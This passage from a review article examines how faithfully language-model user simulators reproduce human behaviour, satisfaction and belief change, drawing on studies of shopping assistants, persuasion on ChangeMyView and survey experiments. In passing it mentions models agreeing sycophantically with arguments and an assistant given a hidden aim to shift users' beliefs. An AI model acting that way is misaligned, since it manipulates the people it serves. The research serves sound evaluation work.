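where F(x) is the share of human cases with a value of x or less, G(x) is the same share for the simulator, and the maximum is over all values of x. If 80% of people but only 30% of simulated users finish within three turns, and the gap is no larger at any other length, the distance is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the distance between two groups of people, both of whom had met the good recommender.

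| Behaviour | Prompted | Retrieval | Fine-tuned | Two human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.017 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.021 |
| Criticising a product | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
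| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.079 |

Both simulators that had learned from human conversations came closer to people than the prompted one did, the retrieval simulator on 10 of the 11 measures and the fine-tuned one on 9. Meshi and colleagues write that retrieval generalised better than fine-tuning, but by their own figures the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the retrieval one on 8 of the 11.

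Acceptance, criticism and questions transferred best. On these, the difference between the fine-tuned simulator and people was within the range of differences between the two human groups across the measures. Conversation length transferred badly, even though leaving is one of the clearest ways to react to a poor assistant. Both trained simulators also matched how often people greet and thank the assistant less closely than the prompted simulator did.

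These distances measure distributional fidelity with the bad recommender, not effect fidelity. A simulator that didn't react to the bad recommender could still score well on any behaviour that hardly changes in people, which may include acceptance. Meshi and colleagues report that both trained simulators, like people, showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations with the bad recommender. This is good evidence that the simulators reacted in the right direction, but weaker evidence that they reacted by the right amount.

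With the bad recommender, a second fine-tuned simulator was further from people than the first on 8 of the 11 measures and closer on only one, even though it had learned from conversations with both recommenders. This is another reason for caution, since training runs may differ a lot by chance, or the scores may depend more on sounding like a shopper than on knowing how shoppers treat a bad assistant.

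The opposite test is more relevant to estimating a baseline reaction, because we would be using records of conversations with a manipulative assistant to estimate how people would react to an honest one. Meshi and colleagues ran this test by giving the retrieval simulator examples only from the bad recommender before it talked to the good one. It was closer to people than the prompted simulator on 9 of the 11 measures. On acceptance, for example, its distance from people was 0.110, compared with 0.305 for the prompted simulator.

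The bad recommender was a little like a manipulative one, since its instructions allowed it to guide users to something near their original request "or simply wear them down". But it was mainly confusing, and shoppers can usually tell when an assistant is confused. They may not notice successful manipulation, so the record of a manipulated user could contain no sign that anything needs correcting.

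None of the simulators wrote like a person. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations told them apart with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. The simulators can evidently reproduce some human reactions even when their text is easy to recognise as artificial.

### Feelings that don't show in the text

Participants reported their own feelings, but for simulated shoppers, a language model read each conversation and estimated how satisfied or frustrated the user was. Meshi and colleagues checked the model's estimates by having it rate the human conversations too. They measured agreement with the participants' own reports using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

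| Comparison | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and the participants themselves | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Human readers and the participants themselves | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Model judge and human readers | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The judge was no worse than human readers, but neither could tell much about how an individual shopper had felt. The judge and the readers agreed with each other far more than with the shopper. Shoppers apparently didn't put most of what they felt into writing, perhaps because an annoyed shopper often just types the next request. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two recommenders.

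A simulator that learns only from messages can learn how people write when they are annoyed without learning how many people are annoyed, because annoyance can go unsaid. That may be enough for testing a shopping assistant. The limitation is more serious when the aim is to estimate what a user would have thought or wanted, since much of that may also go unsaid.

### Simulated users who like everything

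Prompted simulators have long had trouble reacting to poor quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, all now obsolete. Their five tests covered which films simulated users mentioned, whether they liked a film, what they wrote about it, how they asked for recommendations, and how they judged the ones they received.

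In the second test, 100 simulated users, each identified only by a title and surname such as "Ms. Guzman", pretended to have watched each of 400 films and answered yes or no to whether they had liked it. Half the films were well known and half were obscure. If simulated users react to quality as people do, fewer of them should like the films that real viewers rated poorly. With GPT-4, the correlation between real ratings and the share of yes answers was only 0.24 for well-known films and 0.53 for obscure ones. Text-davinci-003 answered yes every time for the well-known films, so its answers had no correlation with real ratings.

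Yoon and colleagues then told each simulated user, at random, that they were not picky, moderately picky or extremely picky about films. This raised GPT-4's correlations to 0.75 and 0.76. The model could evidently predict to some extent which films people dislike, but it didn't do so until the instructions made some users picky. However, the researchers decided how many users would be picky, so the overall share of dislikes partly reflects their choice.

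The fifth test is similar to the comparison of good and bad recommenders, but has only one step. The simulator read a real Reddit request for films, paired with either a reply to that request or a randomly chosen comment, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. It should have accepted the replies and rejected the random comments, but its feedback was sometimes incoherent.

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a later attempt to fix these faults by revising the prompts automatically. With ordinary prompts, the GPT models still gave uniformly positive answers. With the revised prompts, simulated users mentioned almost as wide a variety of items as people did. Entropy, a measure of variety, was 9.27, compared with 10.07 for people and at most 6.64 for the ordinary prompts. But the revision process directly penalised uniform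 sentiment, so more varied opinions are an improvement only if the negative ones are about things people dislike.

### The right order with the wrong scores

Developers often want to know which of several assistants is best, and a simulator's scores can show this even if every score is wrong. In an invented example, people and two simulators rate three assistants from 1 to 10.

| Assistant | People | Generous simulator | Flat simulator |
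|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 9.0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8.8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 8.7 |

Both simulators put the assistants in the right order, so their rank correlation with people is 1, but all their scores are too high. The generous simulator always adds one point, so subtracting a point would correct its scores. Its differences between assistants are exactly right, which gives it perfect effect fidelity. The flat simulator's scores barely change between assistants. Replacing A with C lowers the score by 5 points among people but by only 0.3 in the simulation. The flat simulator's ordinary correlation, which takes the relative size of differences into account, is still 0.95, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change a correlation.

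A developer could use either simulator to choose among the three assistants, but only the generous one to estimate how much worse C treats its users. To estimate how users would rate A, the developer would also need some human ratings to reveal the generous simulator's extra point.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested how closely ratings from simulated conversations match people's ratings of nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They collected 909 conversations from 107 people, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose a problem or topic, talked to a randomly assigned assistant and rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant, and GPT-4o, acting separately as a judge, rated the result.

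Some simulators also received a profile of the person, which GPT-4o had extracted from the real conversation. The profile included details such as the length of the person's messages, how often they asked for clarification and which mathematical concepts they understood. The table shows the rank correlation between human and simulation-based ratings at three levels of detail, with the profile that worked best for each task.

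| | Maths, no profile | Maths, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Each of the 27 groups combines one assistant with one level of difficulty or one type of document. Dou and colleagues emphasise these correlations, and profiles clearly raised them. But profiles didn't improve the ranking of the nine maths tutors, which was already nearly perfect, and agreement about individual conversations stayed low on both tasks.

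The low ranking correlation for writing may reflect how close the assistants' scores were, rather than a failure of the simulators. Seven of the nine assistants had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so even a second group of people might have ranked them differently. The simulated ratings were lower for the two weakest assistants, and the ordinary correlation across all nine was 0.93 when the simulators were given a profile. People also disagreed with each other. When two participants used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time.

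Making simulated messages more realistic didn't always make the ratings more accurate. In maths, GPT-4o was worst at telling simulated messages from human ones when the simulator used a profile of the person's writing style and a length limit, but the correlation across the 27 groups was only 0.63. A profile of how the person interacted, such as how fully they answered questions, gave the best correlation (0.77), although its messages were easier to recognise as simulated.

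These profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to match, so they could include confusion that a poor tutor had caused. That would make them unsuitable for estimating a baseline reaction, for the same reason as a persona drawn from a manipulative conversation. A stricter test would take the profile from a conversation with one assistant and use it to predict the same person's reaction to another.

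Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to score 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5 that their participants had never used. For some of the older assistants, the simulated scores can be compared with the human ones.

| Maths tutor | Human rating | Simulated rating | Correct answers, people | Correct answers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 78% | 76% |
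| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |

People and simulated students rated the assistants in the same order, but people solved more problems with GPT-4o than with GPT-4 Turbo, while simulated students solved more with GPT-4 Turbo. This comparison is rough because the problems were not identical, the version of GPT-4o had changed, and each figure comes from about 50 conversations. Still, it shows why similar ratings of a tutor shouldn't be taken to mean that the tutor helps simulated students and people to the same degree.

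### Simulated shoppers and their human counterparts

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users match particular people when they use a commercial assistant. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as choosing a monitor for up to $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks on the real website as a "digital twin" of each person. The twins' personas drew on a survey of the participants' backgrounds, shopping habits, personalities and daily routines, and on how they had behaved during the tasks.

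| | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions used | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Duplicate product choices | 23% | 45% |
| Satisfaction with the product (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Twins and people sent about the same number of messages, but the twins opened more products and used more of Rufus's suggested questions. The twins' sequences of actions had little in common with people's, with an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases. The twins also chose the same products as one another more often than people did, which is a form of variance compression.

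Sun and colleagues report much better agreement on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. But every participant bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a twin would leave without buying when its human counterpart would.

The twins also rarely complained. Some people were frustrated when Rufus assumed the wrong gender or showed too few options, whereas the twins mostly praised its efficiency and organisation. Each twin had its own conversation, so Rufus may have made fewer mistakes with the twins. Because everyone used the same assistant, the study can't show whether the twins would have been more critical of a worse one.

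The twins' ratings didn't differ significantly from people's on most survey questions, such as whether Rufus was helpful or trustworthy, though a study of 40 people could miss moderate differences. The twins were less satisfied than people with the products they had chosen, whereas simulated users in the customer-service tests gave inflated ratings. A fixed correction that worked in those tests would have made the twins' satisfaction ratings less accurate.

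## Belief updates after reading an argument

An assistant can change a user's beliefs as well as their feelings about the conversation. The simplest way to measure a change in belief is to ask for someone's opinion before and after they read an argument. Researchers have compared people and language models that read the same arguments, so we can look for where simulated changes in belief differ from real ones.

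### Four parts of an update

An update consists of a starting stance, a message, a decision whether to move, and the size of the move. If s is the stance before the message and s′ is the stance after it, then

s′ = s + m × d

where m is 1 if the person moves and 0 if not, and d is how far they move and in which direction. Both m and d depend on the message as well as on the person.

A simulator can get the average amount of movement right and still get m and d wrong. In the invented example of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the argument moved one person by two points, but in the simulation it moved two people by one point each.

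### One simulation for each participant

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the UK for *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. The participants gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On each topic, they then read three comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Participants were randomly assigned a set of comments that leaned for the proposal, leaned against it or was more neutral. After reading the comments, they gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

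Six models then simulated every participant on every topic, so each model had 1,173 updates to predict. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, short personality test results, familiarity with the topic, and real starting stance, along with the same three comments.

| Model | Average difference (person minus simulation) | p-value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.021 | 0.520 | 0.64 |
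| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | <0.001 | 0.90 |

The p-value is the probability of an average difference at least this large if the simulations had no bias in either direction. Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they required a p-value below about 0.008, and only Llama 3.3 met that standard.

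The other five models may still not have simulated people faithfully. If a simulation places one person two points too high and another two points too low, its average difference is zero. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference of the six models but the second-largest error for individuals. Differences also cancelled out between topics and between sets of comments.

The strict threshold reduces the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but it also makes it easier for a simulator to pass, because a simulator passes when the test finds no significant difference. GPT-5.2 would have failed at the usual threshold of 0.05. To show that a simulator's bias is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a bias would matter, and then show that the actual bias is smaller.

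All six models produced the wrong spread of final stances. In most cases they gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error, but its simulated updates depended on how a statement was worded, which hardly affected people. Half the participants had seen each statement in reverse. For example, some read that everyone should receive a basic income, and others read that nobody should. In the simulations, support for basic income fell by 0.54 points after the comments in the first group and by 0.05 points in the second. Among the participants, it fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points. Because the wording was assigned at random, this comparison is a small test of effect fidelity. The wording changed the simulated update by about half a point. It changed the human update by less than a tenth of a point, and that difference was not statistically significant.

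An error of 0.64 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. People often kept their stance, so a program that always predicted no change might do well, but Pohl and colleagues do not report this comparison in their main results.

In a wider test of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, larger models generally had lower error than smaller ones in the same family. The pattern didn't hold across families, where the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash was much more accurate than GPT-5.2. OLMo 3 showed no consistent change in accuracy across successive stages of its later training. Instruction tuning seems to reduce the variety of simulated survey answers, as Jang and colleagues found, but it doesn't obviously explain these errors.

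### The starting stance

Much of the models' success came from being given each person's starting stance. When the same six models had to predict that stance from the rest of the prompt, none reproduced the real distribution, and they again produced too few strong opinions. When they then updated these predicted stances, the final stances of all six were significantly biased.

Pohl and colleagues conclude that models fail to update faithfully from stances they have generated themselves. However, their test compares final stances rather than changes in stance. A simulation that starts two points too low and then shifts exactly as the person did will still finish two points too low. The result shows that the starting error persists, but not that models respond to an argument less accurately when they start from the wrong stance.

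Demographic and personality data did not reliably help, even with the right starting stance. When the researchers removed these data from the prompts of three models, the average difference rose slightly for Qwen3 (from 0.055 to 0.073) and Llama 3.3 (from 0.118 to 0.129), and went from 0.011 to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini. These averages don't measure whether the data improved the match for individuals, but there was probably little to gain, because almost no demographic or personality trait predicted how participants' opinions changed, while starting stance, topic and familiarity did.

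Some models responded to those traits anyway. Agreeableness predicted the simulated updates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3, and ethnicity and educational qualifications predicted those of GPT-5.2. Adding a persona can therefore make simulated updates depend on traits that don't predict how real people update.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found that 12 open models also reproduced people's starting beliefs poorly (*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*). The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, and most dated from 2024 and 2025. The study used data from 341 people in an earlier experiment about immigration or oil and fuel. Each person had rated how strongly they believed three statements, on a scale from 0 to 4. The models received the person's demographic details and personality scores and rated the same statements. The correlation between real and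 simulated ratings was at most 0.31.

Models that reasoned before answering gave lower ratings than people did, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.25, while the other models gave higher ratings, averaging 2.55. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising this. That ability would be useful in an assistant, but a simulator sometimes has to play a person who believes something false.

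An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking people for their starting stance. This is harder when simulating an assistant's users, because a conversation can turn to subjects that no questionnaire covered.

### Which arguments convince people

Even with the right starting stance, the models did not predict which comments a person would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the three comments with the simulation's ranking. The average Kendall's τ ranged from −0.04 to 0.02 across the six models, so the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

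Real participants also disagreed with one another, with some ranking a comment first and others ranking the same comment last, so the average ranks of the 27 comments were close together. If people share no order of preference, one person's ranking wouldn't predict another's either. The near-zero correlations show that the persona didn't help the models work out who would like which comment, but not that the models did worse than a stranger would have. The simulated participants also agreed with one another much more than the real ones did about which comments were persuasive, which is a form of variance compression.

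Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a more natural record of persuasion: discussions on ChangeMyView, where someone who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies from an existing collection of these discussions. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, played the post's author. They read each post with one reply at a time and judged whether the reply had changed the author's view.

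The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, a model that guessed at random would be right half the time, so pₑ is 0.5. GPT-5.5 did best, agreeing with the posters on 58.9% of replies, which gives κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a κ of 0.079, or about 54% agreement.

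The poster's verdict is an imperfect record of persuasion. A poster who changed their mind only after further discussion may have awarded the delta to a later message, in which case the first reply counts as a failure. A delta can also mean anything from a partial concession to a complete change of mind.

These faults lower the best score a model could achieve, but probably not by enough to explain the results. If every delta was genuine and a fifth of the replies without a delta had also changed the poster's mind, a perfect judge would still reach a κ of 0.80. Its κ would fall to 0.178 only if about 82% of the replies without a delta had changed the poster's mind.

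It is less clear how well other people would have done, because Chen and colleagues did not ask human readers to make the same judgments. The models' only information about each poster was the post itself. Their judgments matched one another more than they matched the posters', with κ between 0.19 and 0.55, which the researchers take as a sign that language models share a way of judging arguments. Another possible explanation is that outsiders in general see an argument differently from the person it is aimed at, much as outside readers misjudged the feelings of Meshi and colleagues' shoppers.

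The study gives better evidence on what makes a reply persuasive. Chen and colleagues measured how features of the posts and replies related to the posters' verdicts and, separately, to the combined judgments of the eight models. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with a change of view, and one below 1 means it was associated with no change. Values in brackets are not statistically significant.

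| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | (1.01) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | (1.03) | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | (0.99) | 1.16 |

Long replies with links tended to persuade both people and models. The clearest difference was that people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced words that were not in their own post, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. A developer who relied on simulated users might therefore overrate an assistant that argues in the user's own terms and underrate one that raises something new.

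Formatting such as bullet points had nearly the same odds ratio for people (1.06) as for models (1.05). Chen and colleagues also write that models favour such formatting, but the effect was significant only for the models, whose analysis included eight times as many judgments. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals changed the view of 41.7% of real posters and 24.3% of simulated ones, but this difference is less certain than it looks because only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were of this kind. Whether the post concerned a fact, a value or a policy made no clear difference to agreement.

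Since the forum's discussions are public, the models may have seen some of them in training. This would probably have made their answers more accurate, so it doesn't explain the weak agreement.

### Deciding whether to move

Models with similar κ values can make opposite mistakes. Because there were equal numbers of successful and failed replies, κ equals the share of successful replies a model accepted minus the share of failed replies it accepted. Both shares can be calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.

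| Model and role | Successful replies accepted | Failed replies accepted | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84.0% | 75.2% | 0.088 |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38.2% | 26.8% | 0.114 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, playing the poster | 56.6% | 43.6% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, predicting as an observer | 23.6% | 17.2% | 0.064 |

Gemini, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models were receptive, meaning they mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed. GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen2.5 model were resistant and mostly erred by rejecting replies that had succeeded. MiniMax made both mistakes equally often, but it was inconsistent and gave the same answer in three repeated runs for only 58.5% of replies.

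For the last row, the researchers had the model predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view, instead of playing the poster. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than as posters, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. Gemini's κ changed much less, so the role had little effect on how well it told good arguments from bad ones.

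Chen and colleagues connect this to sycophancy. A model that plays the poster reads an argument addressed directly to it, and its training as an assistant inclines it to agree. People tend to show the opposite pattern, since they expect persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves.

The experiment can't establish which role gives a more realistic rate of persuasion, because the researchers chose equal numbers of successful and failed replies regardless of how often replies succeed on the forum. If most replies fail, the cautious observer might be more realistic. A simulated user has to speak as the user, so it is likely to be prompted in the first person, where models are persuaded more easily. A designer could ask separately, in the third person, whether the user would be persuaded and then pass the answer to the simulator. But the weak agreement in both roles suggests that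 this would mainly change how many simulated users are persuaded, not which ones.

Pohl and colleagues found that all six of their models changed stance too often, while human participants were much more likely to leave theirs unchanged. The researchers suggest that a model trained to follow instructions tends to act when a prompt mentions that it can, but they did not test this.

In the experiment that Proma and colleagues simulated, participants saw other people's opinions rather than arguments chosen by a researcher. After rating a statement, they saw how several others had rated it and why, and could revise their own rating. The measure of conformity was the correlation between how far the others' average lay from the participant's first rating and how far the participant then moved. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for Llama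 3.2 3B, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The exception, Qwen3 4B, showed almost no conformity. The models also changed their ratings more than people did.

Each model updated its own first rating, not that of the person it was simulating, which complicates the comparison. A simulation that started at 0 when the person had started at 3 was further from the others' opinions, or on the other side of them. More varied first ratings can also raise the correlation without any greater tendency to conform. This may have affected the reasoning models, whose first ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.50, compared with 1.25 for people. It is unlikely to explain the other models' results, because their first ratings varied less than people's (1.09), yet they conformed more than the reasoning models did.

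Neither study had participants rate a statement twice without reading anything in between, so some of the measured change may be ordinary variation between repeated ratings.

Rieger and Roesler (2026) found a similar readiness to change answers in *ChatGPT Is a People Pleaser*, an advice-taking experiment of the kind where someone makes an estimate, receives advice and can then revise the estimate. According to Pohl and colleagues, the simulated participants shifted towards the advice far more readily than people did, varied less, and rarely kept their first answer. This matters for testing assistants because much of what they do is give advice. A simulated user who nearly always takes some of it would exaggerate both the influence of a misleading assistant and the usefulness of a helpful one.

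### How far they move

As in the invented example, when people in the UK experiment changed their minds, they tended to move further than the simulations did. Counting cases with no change, the average size of a change was slightly larger in the simulations, but its standard deviation was smaller for every model than the 0.87 for people. Proma and colleagues' finding that models changed their ratings more on average is consistent with this pattern, because frequent small changes can add up to more movement than rare large ones.

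This difference matters for studying manipulation because the few people who completely change their minds may be the ones most at risk, and a simulation in which everyone shifts a little would hide them. Correcting the simulation by reducing every shift by the same proportion would make this worse, since large shifts are already too rare.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies agree that models are poor at predicting which messages will change a particular person's views. A researcher can supply each simulated person's starting stance and could adjust how often simulated people change their views, but neither would correct this weakness.

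The studies differ on whether models are generally too easy to persuade. Three found that nearly every model moved too readily, but three of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested were resistant. The form of the answer may partly explain the difference. Moving one step on a scale is a smaller concession than declaring that a reply has changed your view, so a model that often makes small moves could still not award a delta. Chen and colleagues' models also read the poster's full reasoning, and a long post made them harder to persuade.

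The excess of neutral answers may not be general either. The models in Pohl and colleagues' study tended to choose the middle of the scale on matters of opinion, but the reasoning models in Proma and colleagues' study most often chose "strongly disagree" when rating factual statements, many of which were false. Models probably give fewer neutral answers when they can identify a claim as false.

### Several turns with an assistant

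These errors can accumulate over a conversation. Pohl and colleagues use the term simulation drift for the growth of error when each simulated step starts from the output of the previous one. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a claim at 70 out of 100, and an assistant's arguments don't change her rating. At each turn, her simulation moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the neutral midpoint of 50. It reaches 68 after one turn, 61.8 after five and 57.0 after ten. Each step adds at most two points of error, but after ten turns the simulation is 13 points below her actual rating.

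Pohl and colleagues tested only one step, so drift is a prediction from their results rather than an observation. The error may not keep growing, and in this example it could not exceed 20 points. A simulator might drift less if its instructions repeatedly stated the person's original stance, but this could also keep it from changing its stance when the person would have.

A few studies have followed real people's beliefs through a whole conversation. *DEBATE* (2025) provides data from three rounds of conversation between people, rather than between a person and an assistant. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes debating a controversial topic with a language model that had been given the opposite opinion. The people's opinions shifted slightly, while the model's shifted substantially. A simulated user built on a similar model could change its opinion just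 as easily, although the model in this study was not simulating a user.

The closest test so far is by Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had people discuss claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which argued against the side each person leaned towards. In the standard version, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's four messages, and at the end. People who discussed an unrelated topic changed their ratings significantly less, so repeated rating alone does not explain the change.

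Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early in the conversation and then partly reversed the change. Measuring ratings only at the beginning and end would have missed the reversal. A simulator that changes its rating slightly at every turn would match neither group, even if its average final rating were correct.

Moore and colleagues compared these conversations with simulated ones. GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the belief ratings, and scored how human the person seemed from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0, an ordinary prompted simulator 64.7, and a simulator built around GPT-5.4 mini 81.3. The last of these keeps an explicit record of several connected beliefs and updates their probabilities after each message. Its score is encouraging, but it comes from another language model and measures how plausible a conversation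 looks. A simulated person could change their mind believably when the real person would not have changed theirs.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict real changes in belief. In the experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice over five to ten turns, and some versions of the assistant had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. Language models then predicted how much each person's belief had shifted, and their predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

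These correlations are moderate, but higher than the weak agreement in the single-message studies would suggest. One likely reason is that a conversation includes the person's own replies, which can show whether they accept or resist the advice. A simulated user lacks this evidence because it has to produce the replies itself.

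## Average effects of a message and shifts in preference over time

A simulator that can't predict which people an argument will persuade might still predict how far the argument moves people on average, because its errors about individuals can cancel out. Researchers often need only the average, for example to choose between two versions of a vaccination leaflet. This average, called the average treatment effect, is the average response of people who received the message minus the average response of people who did not.

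### Predicting survey experiments

In the best-known test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would respond to the material in each experiment. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated responses in two conditions. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

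The later journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports a strong correlation between predicted and actual effects, which held for prominent open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts them at about twice the real size. He also notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

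A second archive covers 15 megastudies, experiments that each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations there were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that a simulator can do well across a mixed archive by predicting which topics people change their minds about easily, whereas within a megastudy it has to distinguish between interventions with the same aim.

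A simulator's predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be off by a factor of two, because correlation ignores scale, as in the invented ratings of three assistants. If the simulator doubles every effect, it doesn't matter to a campaign that only wants the best of several messages. But a campaign that needs at least 4 points of extra support to justify its costs might go ahead with a message that really adds only 2.

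The error also affects researchers who use simulations to plan studies with people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, they need about 1,570 people in each of two groups. If a simulation predicts an effect of 0.2, they will recruit only about 393 per group, and their chance of detecting the smaller, true effect falls to about 29%. They might then conclude that a message with a small but real effect doesn't work.

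### Repeating 156 published studies

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested a wider range of psychology. They randomly chose 10 articles from each of five leading psychology and management journals, which gave them 156 studies. Each asked participants to read a scenario and respond to it. They then replaced the participants with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, generating one simulated response for every person in the original study.

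The researchers counted an effect as reproduced if the simulation showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction. They looked separately at main effects, where one factor changes the response, and interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
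| Significant main effect where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Rank correlation with human effect sizes | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average effect size ÷ human average | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

By Cui and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 produced a significant result for about 85% of the main effects that were significant in people, but also for 68% of those that were not. A significant simulated effect is therefore only weak evidence that people would show one. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, and Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated participants might reveal it because they don't get tired or distracted. This could explain some of the extra effects, but it would be surprising if most of the null results in leading journals were mistakes.

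The rank correlations of about 0.5 are much lower than the 0.85 in the survey experiments. Cui and colleagues describe them as comparable to those from earlier projects that repeated studies with new people, so part of the gap may come from noise in the original results. The two figures also measure different things. Cui and colleagues expressed every effect in the direction the original study found, so their correlation barely reflects whether the models correctly predicted that a treatment would raise or lower a response. The correlations were higher for psychology (about 0.59) than for management (about 0.34).

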